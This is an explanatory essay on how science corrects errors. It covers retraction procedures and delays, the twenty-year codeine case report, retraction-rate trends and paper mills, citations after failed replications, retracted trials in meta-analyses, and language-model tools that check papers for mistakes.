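A researcher who finds a mistake in someone else's paper cannot change the paper. Only the journal can attach a notice, so a mistake can stay in the literature for years after other specialists have found it.

### Who can stop a report

A reader who suspects a mistake can write to the authors or the journal, or post a comment on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, often under pseudonyms. PubPeer's rules limit comments to facts, logic and publicly verifiable information. Authors and editors are free to ignore these comments. If a reader complains to the journal, the editor normally asks the authors for an explanation. An editor who suspects misconduct may then ask the authors' university or hospital to investigate, because an employer can demand laboratory notebooks and interview staff.

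A report can fail at any of these steps, and everyone who could move it along has something to lose.

| Person | How a report can end with them | What they risk by pursuing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Keeps quiet or gives up | Time, enemies, a lawsuit |
| Authors | Don't reply, or withhold the data | Their reputation, perhaps their jobs |
| Editor and publisher | Reject the complaint, or wait for someone else to investigate | Legal threats, staff time, embarrassment |
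| Authors' institution | Declines to investigate, or clears the authors | Its reputation, a dispute with a valued employee |

Readers who question published work can be sued. After the Data Colada bloggers questioned the data in four papers by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School, she sued them and the university for $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims over a year later, in September 2024. Critics can also lose their privacy. Retraction Watch's *A journal named a sleuth in a correction* (2026) describes how *BMC Nephrology* printed an email from the authors that named the woman who had reported the problem, without her permission. The publisher called it an administrative error.

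Bishop (2026), in *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, writes that journals may hesitate to act on reported errors because they risk damage to their reputation and lawsuits from authors, and because proper checks take staff time.

Her analysis also shows how much retractions depend on volunteers. She looked at 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 58% had received a PubPeer comment beforehand, compared with the 10–20% she had expected. The ten most prolific commenters she could identify were the first to comment on 27% of the papers. If a few of these people lost interest, or were scared off by a lawsuit, the retraction rate for influential papers might well fall even if the papers were no better.

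About 35% of papers retracted since PubPeer began in October 2012 (20,784 of 59,843) had been commented on there before retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026). The median time from the first comment to the retraction was ten months. We can't conclude that the comments caused the retractions, since the same critics may also have written to the journals. The figures also leave out comments on papers that weren't retracted.

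### A retraction that took twenty years

In August 2006 *The Lancet* published *Pharmacogenetics of morphine poisoning in a breastfed neonate of a codeine-prescribed mother*, a short report on a baby boy who had died the year before. His mother had a prescription for Tylenol with codeine, and the body converts codeine into morphine. The first author, the pharmacologist Gideon Koren of Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), attributed the death to morphine in her breast milk. Health agencies around the world then warned nursing mothers against codeine. Doctors increasingly prescribed stronger, more easily abused opioids instead, according to Zipursky and Juurlink's *The Implausibility of Neonatal Opioid Toxicity from Breastfeeding* (2020).

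Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026) says that in 2008 *The Lancet* printed a letter from the toxicologist Nicholas Bateman and colleagues, who asked whether breast milk could deliver a fatal dose of morphine. Koren's team replied that the mother converted codeine into morphine unusually quickly, and the journal left the report in place.

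Twelve years later, Zipursky and Juurlink pointed out that the baby's blood had contained about 100 times as much codeine as breast milk could explain. This undermined Koren's reply, because fast conversion might account for extra morphine but not for extra codeine. Juurlink asked *The Lancet* to retract the report. Two Canadian journals that had published columns by Koren about the case also received retraction requests.

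The Canadian editors sought an independent peer review, agreed with the reviewers that the findings were unreliable, and retracted the columns (*We did the right thing*, Toronto Star, November 2020). *The Lancet* instead referred the matter to SickKids, which Koren had left in 2015 after a scandal over his drug-testing laboratory. The hospital concluded this was a scientific disagreement. Juurlink says it had only asked Koren and three co-authors whether they stood by their findings. The hospital was scrutinizing more than 400 of Koren's papers, so it was not simply protecting him, but its answer ended the complaint for the time being.

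The case reopened after a journalist from the *New Yorker* interviewed Parvaz Madadi, one of Koren's former doctoral students. On January 20, 2026, she wrote to *The Lancet* with a new allegation that Koren had falsified toxicological data. The magazine published its investigation a few days later. On February 3, the journal attached an expression of concern and asked the hospital to reexamine the case. In *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report*, Madadi recalls defending the paper as a student, before she worked on death investigations as a forensic toxicologist.

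This time the hospital concluded that the authors had falsified the report by omitting key data, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet retracts report by former SickKids pediatrician on infant's death* (2026). Alberga (2026) reports in *The fallout of a Lancet study* that the missing data were the concentrations of codeine and acetaminophen in the baby's blood and the codeine in his stomach. *The Lancet* retracted the report on November 19, 2026, 18 years after printing Bateman's letter and six years after Juurlink's request.

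The Canadian journals were quicker largely because they asked whether the findings were reliable, an easier question that outside experts could answer from published evidence. *The Lancet* waited for the authors' institution, although COPE's guidelines allow a journal to retract a clearly unreliable paper whether or not anyone committed misconduct. An investigation with access to the records may have been needed to establish exactly what the authors had left out, but the codeine concentration was already in Zipursky and Juurlink's review.

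Editors can act quickly when an error is undeniable. Wolsink (2026) describes in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* how she noticed that three papers on detecting lies from brain recordings (EEG) had used her public dataset, which contained no such recordings. A decision to retract came three days after a comment.

### What happens to most reports

Most errors don't attract a magazine investigation, as the famous codeine report did. In 2016 David Allison and colleagues described in *Nature* how they had noticed many serious errors while compiling lists of new articles on obesity and nutrition. They wrote to authors or journals about more than 25 of them before giving up because the work took too much time. Editors were often slow, and some journals that accepted that an error invalidated a paper were still reluctant to retract it. One journal's discounted fee for publishing their criticism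 was $1,716.

Allison's team found it hard to get a response, even though they were well-known statisticians who knew exactly what was wrong. They did not choose the errors at random, so we can't calculate a success rate from their experience.

Many journals don't publish criticism at all. In a 2022 study, Tom Hardwicke and colleagues examined the policies of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 disciplines. Only 63% accepted letters, commentaries or online comments about papers they had published. Those that set limits typically allowed about 1,000 words and gave critics 12 weeks to respond. That is too little time for almost any criticism that requires obtaining the data and rerunning the analysis, let alone repeating the study. Whamond, who studied psychology journals' policies as a student under Vazire and Hardwicke, found in *Post-publication reviewing* (2026) that few of the journals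 were open about whether they accepted critiques.

Hardwicke's team sampled 2,066 articles from 2018, all in journals that accepted critiques of their papers, and found that only 1.9% had received any. Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions were unchanged. These figures don't show whether critics seldom find anything important or authors seldom admit it.

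Image duplication is a better test of how journals respond, because anyone can see the evidence in the paper. In 2016 the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues reported on 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals, whose images Bik had examined by eye. In 782 of them (3.8%), the same image was presented as showing different experiments. At least half of these papers had features that suggested deliberate manipulation, such as a rotated or altered copy. Bik reported the papers to the journals, but about five years later the journals had corrected or retracted only about a third of them.

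A journal that looks for such problems itself can do better. Bik and colleagues (2018) worked with *Molecular and Cellular Biology* to screen 960 of its papers and found duplicated images in 59. The journal corrected 41 papers, retracted five, and took no action on 13. Most of the duplications seemed to be mistakes in assembling the figures. Staff spent about six hours on each published case but only about half an hour on each problem they caught before publication, which is a good reason to screen manuscripts.

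Response rates are low for other kinds of complaint too. José Luis Ortega and Lorena Delgado-Quirós (2023) classified the PubPeer comments on more than 17,000 papers. Of the papers whose problems seemed to call for a notice, only 21.5% had received one. Some of the comments may have been wrong, but it is unlikely that almost four in five were.

Corrections are much more common than retractions. Paul Hauptman and colleagues (2014) counted about four correction notices for every 100 articles in 20 medical journals. Roughly a quarter of the corrected articles, or about one in 100 of all articles, had an error serious enough to change how readers should interpret the data. By comparison, researchers who rechecked papers in economics and political science found coding errors in about a quarter of them. Many of those errors were harmless, and the fields are different, but journals probably correct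 only a minority of the mistakes in their papers.

The type of notice does not reliably show how serious an error was. Gizmodo reports that a medical journal published 138 invented case studies, supposedly to protect patients' confidentiality, and later issued corrections. Juurlink thinks one of the case studies, about a baby exposed to opioids through breast milk, should have been retracted. By contrast, *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a trial of long COVID treatments because the authors had not reported the dose of one drug. It published a new version the same day, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026).

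Publishers sometimes alter articles without telling readers. René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist who looks for problem papers, and his colleagues documented 131 articles with these "stealth corrections." The changes might fix an error, but someone who has already read the paper has no way of learning about them.

### How often journals retract papers

In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) measured retraction incidence, the share of papers published in a given year that journals later retracted. This is easier to interpret than the number of retractions per year, which newspapers often report, because it accounts for growth in the number of papers. Their database covered more than 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021, of which about 31,000 were retracted.

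For papers published in 2021, the incidence was 0.12%, or about one in 830. Venturini and colleagues compared three models, in which the incidence stayed constant, rose in a straight line, or grew exponentially:

incidence in year t = i₀ × e^(g(t − t₀))

Here i₀ is the incidence in the starting year t₀ and g is the growth rate. The exponential model fitted best by far. They estimated that the incidence doubles every (ln 2)/g = 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 6.0), which is growth of about 13% a year, or roughly 36-fold over the whole period.

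The median time from publication to retraction fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years in the last decade of the data. Venturini and colleagues take the decline as a sign that journals now detect problems faster, but part of it must come from how they measured it. They collected their data in October 2025, so a retracted paper from 2018 can have waited at most about seven years, whereas one from 1992 could have waited over 30. If a 2021 paper contains an error that takes as long to resolve as the codeine report did, it won't enter the figures until 2041.

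The overall rate hides large differences. The table shows how quickly incidence has grown for some of the countries and publishers in the study.

| Papers from | Time for retraction incidence to double |
|---|---|
| All sources | 5.6 years |
| China | 3.5 years |
| Russia | 4.3 years |
| Taylor & Francis | 4.4 years |
| Springer Science+Business Media | 4.9 years |
| United States, Nature Portfolio, Oxford University Press | Flat or falling recently |

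Papers from China and India had about 4.5 times the overall retraction rate in 2021, and those from the United States had about a fifth of it. Computer science also had about 4.5 times the overall rate, though databases cover its conference papers inconsistently, which may inflate the figure. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider gap between fields, with 1.6% of 2022 papers in electrical engineering and computer science retracted, compared with 0.08% in physics.

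A country's rate depends on how many bad papers its researchers publish, which journals they use and how closely anyone checks their work, so these figures are not a ranking of honesty. Low rates in the United States could mean that its researchers make fewer serious errors, or that its universities are better at resisting complaints.

### Mass retractions and the rising count

In 2023 journals issued more than 14,000 retraction notices, the highest annual total that Zhou and colleagues found. Over 8,000 of that year's retractions came from Hindawi, a publisher that Wiley had bought in 2021. Hindawi's journals published many special issues, which are collections of papers on one topic run by guest editors. Paper mills exploited this system by using their own people or invented reviewers to approve manuscripts. Wiley paused the special issues in late 2022, retracted papers in large batches,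 and later dropped the Hindawi name.

The journal *Bioengineered*, published by Taylor & Francis, is going through a similar process. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) describes how the journal began investigating a surge of submissions and requests to change author lists in 2021. An analysis led by Aquarius later drew attention to the problem. In July 2025 the publisher stopped accepting new papers and put "under investigation" notices on more than 1,000 papers it had already published. The 119 retractions came in October 2026, five years after the first concerns.

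In a mass retraction, unlike in the codeine case, the publisher can often retract papers on evidence that someone faked the peer review, without showing that any particular result is wrong. This policy is sensible because nobody has time to investigate thousands of papers individually, and a fake review gives readers no reason to trust the work. But it means that retraction counts partly measure corrupt publishing rather than scientific error. Zhou and colleagues attribute over 6,400 retractions in 2024 and 2025 to fake peer review.

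Two or three publishers account for half of all retractions of papers from 2021, so the global retraction rate can jump when one of them cleans up its journals, even if researchers' behavior has not changed.

The retraction rate can rise because a larger share of papers deserve retraction or because journals retract a larger share of those that do. Daniele Fanelli argued in 2013 that the growth in retractions was mostly a good sign. More journals had started to retract papers, but the number of retractions per retracting journal had not risen. We might expect that number to rise if fraud were spreading.

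There is also evidence that fraud has increased. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of papers suspected of coming from paper mills was doubling every 1.5 years, while retractions were doubling every 3.3 years. At those rates, suspected papers would increase 16-fold over six years and retractions only about 3.5-fold. This evidence is not conclusive either, because the count of suspected papers also depends on how hard people look for them.

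Venturini and colleagues give a different argument that the problem is system-wide. The share of active authors with a retracted paper has grown at almost the same rate as the share of retracted papers, which they think is hard to explain by editorial changes alone. Their argument seems weak to me because every retracted paper has authors, so both shares would rise together if editors became stricter.

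A better approach is to apply the same test to papers from different years. Bik did this with papers published from 1995 to 2014 and found that problematic images had become much more common in the later years. Her standards presumably didn't depend on a paper's age, so policing can't easily explain the increase. Image-editing software may explain some of it, because it makes both fraud and careless copying easier. Both fraud and policing have probably grown, but nobody knows in what proportion.

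### How many papers deserve retraction

Whether 0.12% is too low depends on how many papers have faults serious enough for retraction. One way to find out is to survey scientists about their own conduct. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined such surveys and found that 1.97% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%).

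People may not confess even in an anonymous survey. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* reports a Dutch survey of 6,813 researchers that used a randomized response method to encourage honest answers. In this method, chance decides whether a person answers truthfully or gives a prescribed answer. A "yes" therefore incriminates nobody, but analysts who know the odds can calculate the overall share of true admissions. An estimated 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years, and 4.2% had falsified it. These estimates are higher than Fanelli's despite covering a shorter time. But such methods can overstate rare behavior if a few respondents misunderstand the instructions.

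Neither survey measured the share of papers that contain falsified data. Suppose that 2% of scientists falsify data, that each paper has five authors, and that dishonest authors are spread randomly among papers. If dishonest authors falsify data in one of every 20 papers they write, about 0.5% of all papers are affected, compared with about 5% if they do it in half of their papers.

Estimates based on the papers themselves avoid this problem. At least half of the papers with duplicated images in Bik's study, or about 1.9% of all the papers she examined, looked deliberately manipulated. In 2023 *Nature* reported an estimate by Adam Day, whose company sells software for detecting suspicious papers, that 1.5–2% of all papers published in 2022 closely resembled paper mill products.

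So 2% is a reasonable starting point. If 2% of papers deserved retraction, a retraction rate of 0.12% would cover at most 6% of them (0.12/2). The true share would be lower if journals retracted some papers for other reasons.

Both numbers in this ratio are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 0.41% of papers published in 2022, more than three times Venturini's figure for 2021. But they used a different, smaller database, and mass retractions may explain much of the 2022 peak. Databases also differ in what they count. Bishop's source, the Problematic Paper Screener, lists over 134,000 papers that journals have retracted, removed or withdrawn, while Zhou and colleagues collected about 55,000 retractions.

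The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices.

| Share of papers that deserve retraction | Most that an incidence of 0.12% could reach | Most that an incidence of 0.41% could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24% | 82% |
| 1% | 12% | 41% |
| 2% | 6% | about 20% |
| 4% | 3% | about 10% |

The top row is conceivable. *Molecular and Cellular Biology* retracted only five of its 59 papers with duplicated images. If the same proportion of the 3.8% of papers in which Bik found duplicated images deserved retraction, that would be about 0.3% of biomedical papers, and a retraction rate of 0.12% could cover more than a third of them. But Bik could not have seen other problems, such as invented data or biased randomization, so the total share of papers with problems may be well above 4%.

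Using a more direct approach, Richardson and colleagues expected journals to retract only about a quarter of the suspected paper-mill products the team had identified. That share is higher than the 6% in our example, but somebody had already flagged these papers, and we should expect journals to retract a smaller share of those that nobody has noticed.

### Errors that need no notice

Some scientists would object that a low retraction rate is partly healthy, because many wrong findings come from neither misconduct nor mistakes. About half of the claims that SCORE retested failed in new data, and few people want journals to retract half of the papers in social science. Many of those studies were competent but had bad luck or too few participants. Retracting them would punish honest researchers and hide results that belong in later summaries of the evidence. It would also remove some true claims,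 since a failed replication can itself be wrong.

This is a good reason not to judge journals by the share of false claims they retract, and it is why the estimate above started from 2% rather than 50%. But authors and institutions can call almost any criticism a scientific disagreement, as SickKids did, and editors who want to avoid trouble have reason to accept that answer.

It seems fairer to judge authors by whether they gave readers the relevant evidence than by whether they still defend their conclusions. Toxicologists can disagree in good faith about how much codeine passes into breast milk. But the 2006 report left out the level of codeine in the baby's blood, so its readers could not have that debate until someone else published the figure.

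## Whether corrections change what scientists cite and use

Finding an error helps only if scientists then stop relying on the faulty claim. Researchers usually test whether this happens by counting citations before and after a failed replication or a retraction. In medicine, they can also check whether the reviews and guidelines that doctors use include retracted trials.

### Citations after a failed replication

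*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations to 98 psychology articles from 2008 that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, which was not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 of the same replications and also found little sign that citations had adjusted to the results.

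One reason may be that search engines favor highly cited papers, so a famous study appears above the replication that contradicts it. Von Hippel's suggested remedies, listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Methods*, include software that checks a bibliography for replications of the studies it cites.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from the Open Science Collaboration's replication project and the two led by Camerer. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. Those that failed gained about 16 more citations a year, and this gap did not change significantly after the replications came out.

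The citation gap existed before anyone ran the replications, so the failed replications can't have caused it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers accept weaker evidence for more interesting claims, though they could not test this. In the psychology project alone, the gap was small and not statistically significant. The important finding for error correction is that citations to the papers that failed to replicate did not fall afterwards relative to citations to those that replicated.

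The largest study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), is somewhat more encouraging. It compared the later citations of 228 papers that had failed to replicate with what their earlier trends predicted. Average predicted citations fell from about 24 a year to 21, or 14%, and the decline grew with time. But the study had no comparison group of successful replications, and psychologists were becoming more skeptical of small studies in the same years, so these papers might have lost citations anyway. Von Hippel's design deals with this problem, but with only 98 papers it could easily have missed a decline of 14%. The most plausible reading of both studies is that citations fall slightly after a failed replication.

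### What a citation count leaves out

Authors sometimes cite a paper to criticize it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read papers that cited the failed studies after the replications and found that 12% acknowledged the failure. If total citations fell by 14%, and 12% of the remaining ones were critical where none had been before, uncritical citations would fall by 24% (1 − 0.86 × 0.88), so the total count alone would understate the correction. Counting citations also doesn't separate papers that rely on a study's finding from those that only use its questionnaire.

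Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, dealt with this by reading the citations. They chose four psychological claims contradicted by replications with 23 to 211 times as many participants as the original studies. The table shows the two most cited papers. One claimed that facial expressions influence feelings, and the other that using self-control depletes it.

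| | Facial feedback (1988) | Ego depletion (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable citations before the replication | 88% | 79% |
| Favorable citations afterwards | 78% | 77% |
| Citing articles that mention the replication, first full year | 13% | 20% |
| Citing articles that mention the replication, 2019 | 41% | 18% |

Scientists can have good reasons to stand by a finding after a failed replication. Across the four cases, 60 articles cited both the original study and the replication but still cited the original favorably. About half of these defended it, mostly by pointing to differences in method. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several replications from the Open Science Collaboration's project in which the original authors found problems with the replication data. The project's records still list these replications as failures, so corrections to replications may not spread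 well either.

But most authors who cited the facial feedback and ego depletion papers didn't mention the replications, let alone defend the papers against them. Four prominent cases may not be typical, though less famous replications presumably attract even less notice.

### Citations after a retraction

Retraction has a much larger effect on citations. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of matched papers. Citations of the retracted papers fell from about five a year to two, while citations of the matched papers rose from four to five. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found a similar pattern in 11,788 retracted biomedical papers. Before retraction, they had about 1.3 times as many citations as comparable papers. Two years after, they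 had 0.47 times as many, a relative fall of 64%.

The difference from failed replications may be partly because a retraction notice is attached to the paper itself, where readers are more likely to see it. Retraction is also a stronger judgment against a paper, since a failed replication is easier to dispute.

Many retracted papers are still cited. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that 53% of a random sample of 397 retracted papers had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and one paper had 637. Anyone citing these papers could have learned of almost all the retractions from the open database OpenAlex, which flagged 392 of them. Mohasel Arjomandi cites a study by Hsiao and Schneider in which only 5.4% of the passages that cited a paper after its retraction mentioned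 the retraction.

However, only about one in 200 biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 cited a paper that had been retracted in an earlier year. Azoulay and colleagues, cited by Mohasel Arjomandi, found that related articles also lose 5–10% of their citations after a retraction and that the field receives less funding. These losses may keep people from building on other bad work, but they may also penalize scientists who did nothing wrong.

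Retracted papers also end up in the training data for language models. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public training collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. The collection had no mention of the retraction for 79% of them. Gracia did not test whether models repeat these papers' claims.

### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, and on meta-analyses, which combine the studies' results into a single estimate. They rarely base a treatment on one trial. A retracted trial can therefore influence treatment through a review even if doctors never read the trial.

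In the VITALITY project, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*) identified 1,330 retracted randomized trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included data from them. To measure the effect of the retracted trials, they reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses and then reran each one without those trials.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
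|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 15.7% |

About four in five meta-analyses kept the same direction and statistical significance without the retracted trials. Those with few trials changed most often. The study did not test the effect of removing sound trials, which could also change the result of a small meta-analysis. The figures therefore measure how far the published conclusions depended on retracted data, and some of those conclusions would have been fragile anyway.

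A review of drugs for nausea after surgery combined 19 trials and found that patients given droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than those given granisetron. Removing the retracted trials left only three, which showed no clear difference. All eight trials behind the review's estimate of dizziness risk from droperidol had also been retracted. A 2014 guideline that drew on this review described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established.

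Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews with substantially distorted results, and 157 guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from them. These documents did not necessarily give bad advice. The 2014 guideline, for example, did not use the comparison between droperidol and granisetron. Another guideline, on infertility, advised against using drugs such as letrozole alone because they offered no benefit over clomiphene. Removing one retracted trial from a review that the guideline used changed the estimated effect on the number of mature egg follicles, but this does not show that the advice about treating couples was wrong.

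At least 38% of the 847 reviews came out after one of their trials had been retracted. Their authors could have avoided the problem by checking each trial against a retraction database. The other reviews could be corrected only by revising them after publication, which seldom happens. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) cites a figure of 5% for reviews that were corrected after a retraction.

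One retraction can also be a reason to check an author's other trials. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) links the VITALITY trials to authors with many retractions, including 30 with between 33 and 221 each.

### How a false claim can become accepted fact

In these cases somebody had published the correction. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modeled what happens when the evidence against a claim often goes unpublished. The model works as follows:

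1. Scientists begin with some degree of belief in a claim, such as 50%.
2. Someone tests it, with a false positive rate of α and a false negative rate of β.
3. Researchers publish every positive result, but only a share ρ of the negative ones.
4. Readers update their belief as if researchers had published everything. A positive result multiplies the odds on the claim by (1 − β)/α, and a negative one multiplies them by β/(1 − α).
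5. Testing continues until belief rises high enough for scientists to accept the claim as fact, or falls low enough for them to reject it.

Suppose that tests of false claims come out positive 5% of the time (α = 0.05) and tests of true claims come out negative 40% of the time (β = 0.4). Each published positive result then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 12, and each negative result multiplies them by 0.42. Negative results count for less because studies with 60% power often miss real effects. If scientists start at even odds, accept a claim when they think it is 99% likely to be true, and reject it at 1%, they need two consecutive positive results to accept it but six consecutive negative results to reject it.

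For a false claim, the share of published tests that are positive is α/(α + ρ(1 − α)). The table shows how this share and the claim's chance of acceptance depend on ρ.

| Negative results published (ρ) | Published tests that are positive | Chance that scientists accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 20% | 21% | 29% |
| 10% | 34% | 78% |
| 5% | 51% | 98% |

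A true claim has at least a 99% chance of acceptance in every row, so publication bias causes harm almost entirely by getting false claims accepted. If researchers publish less than about 15% of negative results, the average published test raises belief in a false claim. Requiring more evidence before accepting the claim doesn't help then, because the additional evidence also tends to support it.

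Publication rates for negative results can be very low. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative. They presented another five negative trials as positive. Selective analysis adds to the problem by raising the actual false-positive rate above the 5% that readers assume.

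The model's assumption that readers never allow for unpublished results is pessimistic. With ρ at 10%, readers who correctly allowed for them would multiply the odds by only 2.7 for each published positive result and divide them by about 10 for each negative one, so a single published negative result would outweigh two positive ones. But the model also assumes that readers see every published result, which is optimistic because unread negative results have no more effect than unpublished ones. Most authors who cited the ego depletion paper did not mention its replication.

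Nissen and colleagues also describe forces that could limit the damage. A negative result becomes more interesting, and so easier to publish, once most scientists believe the claim it contradicts. This seems to have happened with the theory that animals prefer symmetrical mates. The first papers all reported strong effects, and a growing share of later ones found none. When the model includes this tendency, scientists accept far fewer false claims. They add that their model applies to minor facts that rest on a dozen or two studies, not to conclusions such as the link between smoking and cancer, which rest on far more research and have survived well-funded attempts to discredit them.

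### Correction through use

Ioannidis argued in 2012 that science does not automatically correct itself. Vazire and the psychologist Alex Holcombe have argued that scientists need to build ways of correcting errors and measure how well they work. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* (2024) makes a similar case for replication, which it says is now too rare to rely on.

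In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), 13 psychologists each explained why they had lost confidence in one of their own published findings. A survey for the same project suggested that such doubts are common among scientists but rarely become public.

Others think science can correct itself without formal notices. Scientists who build on a false claim eventually find that their own work fails. They may drop the claim without announcing it, and the old paper does little harm because nobody uses it any more.

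Von Hippel's *When Does Science Self-Correct?* describes two historical claims that failed replication. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, one of Germany's leading chemists, announced that he had made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. BASF asked a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, to repeat it, and Bosch found that the nitrogen came from contamination in Ostwald's iron catalyst. Ostwald complained that BASF had given the job to a "know-nothing chemist", but he couldn't make the process work at BASF either and withdrew his patent application. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have achieved nuclear fusion at low temperature. Within six months several laboratories had failed to replicate the result, and the US Department of Energy declined to support further work on it.

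Von Hippel thinks these errors were discovered quickly because the claims had valuable uses and chemists could specify the conditions exactly. BASF needed ammonia, and Ostwald's process did not produce it. When a school program fails, by contrast, its supporters can always blame the teachers or the setting.

In his other example, the chemist Fritz Haber tried to extract gold from seawater after the First World War to help pay Germany's reparations. Haber relied on an 1878 article that put the concentration of gold at 65 micrograms per liter. His backers had built him a laboratory on an ocean liner by the time he discovered, in 1923, that the true figure was more than 10,000 times lower. Using the figure did expose the error, as the defense predicts, but only after 45 years and a great deal of wasted work.

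The defense also fails when people can act on a false claim without anything visibly going wrong. When nursing mothers avoided codeine because of the 2006 report, their babies were safe from the drug whether the report was right or wrong, so avoiding it could not have exposed the mistake. Similarly, a doctor who gives a useless drug will see many patients recover anyway. In addition, cold fusion and Ostwald's ammonia are famous because somebody caught the errors, so they can't show how many other errors went unnoticed.

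Scientists can also lose interest in a claim without anyone having corrected it. *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes psychological theories as fading largely because researchers get bored with them. True theories can fade this way too, and a student who finds an abandoned paper may have no way to know why others stopped citing it.

Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) offer a more practical version of the defense in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*. They simulated a system in which scientists publish first and then replicate mainly the findings that attract interest. Nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, so checking every article would waste effort on claims that hardly anyone uses. Interest is a sensible basis for deciding what to replicate. According to *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices*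 (2019), too, a false finding that everyone ignores is fairly harmless, and the real danger is false findings that a field accepts.

Replication corrects errors only if scientists notice when a popular finding fails to replicate. Ego depletion was as popular as any finding in Hardwicke's study, and its replication had more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories. Three years later, about four in five articles citing the original paper did not cite the replication.

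## AI systems as checkers of scientific papers

Most papers go unchecked after publication because checking takes skilled people a long time. A language model can read a paper in minutes, often for less than a dollar, so it could in principle check every manuscript and published paper. The benefit would depend on how many errors it finds and how many false alarms people have to sort through.

### How a checker works

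A typical checker uses two models. The first reads the paper and lists possible errors, and the second deletes those that look like false alarms. People then verify a sample of the remaining items to measure the checker's precision. They measure its detection rate by planting errors in other papers.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) divides a paper into parts, uses more computing time on the densest ones, and merges the results into one report. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* why they don't just run one model many times. If each run lists ten problems and has a 10% chance of including the one critical error, ten runs would leave someone with about 100 candidates to sort through and, if the runs are independent, would still have a 35% chance of missing the critical error.

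Other checkers use software tools. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built one called Skepthical, which tests equations with algebra software, recalculates numbers with code, and reads the papers that a manuscript cites. Requiring these steps seems to help. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had the same instructions and access to the cited papers but never retrieved any. It caught 27% of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers, while Skepthical caught 47%. Skepthical had no advantage in machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training already covered that literature well.

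### An audit of 2,500 papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a two-model checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The researchers told it to ignore matters of opinion, such as novelty, and report only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of the papers. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in the mathematics.

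To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed that 263 (83.2%) were real mistakes. Most were minor, but the researchers judged 86 to be substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. In one paper, a single mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. The false alarms often had mundane causes. In one case, text-recognition software dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported an error in a correct formula.

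To measure the detection rate, the researchers took five of their own papers, made three copies of each, and planted six mistakes in every copy. On average over three runs, the checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

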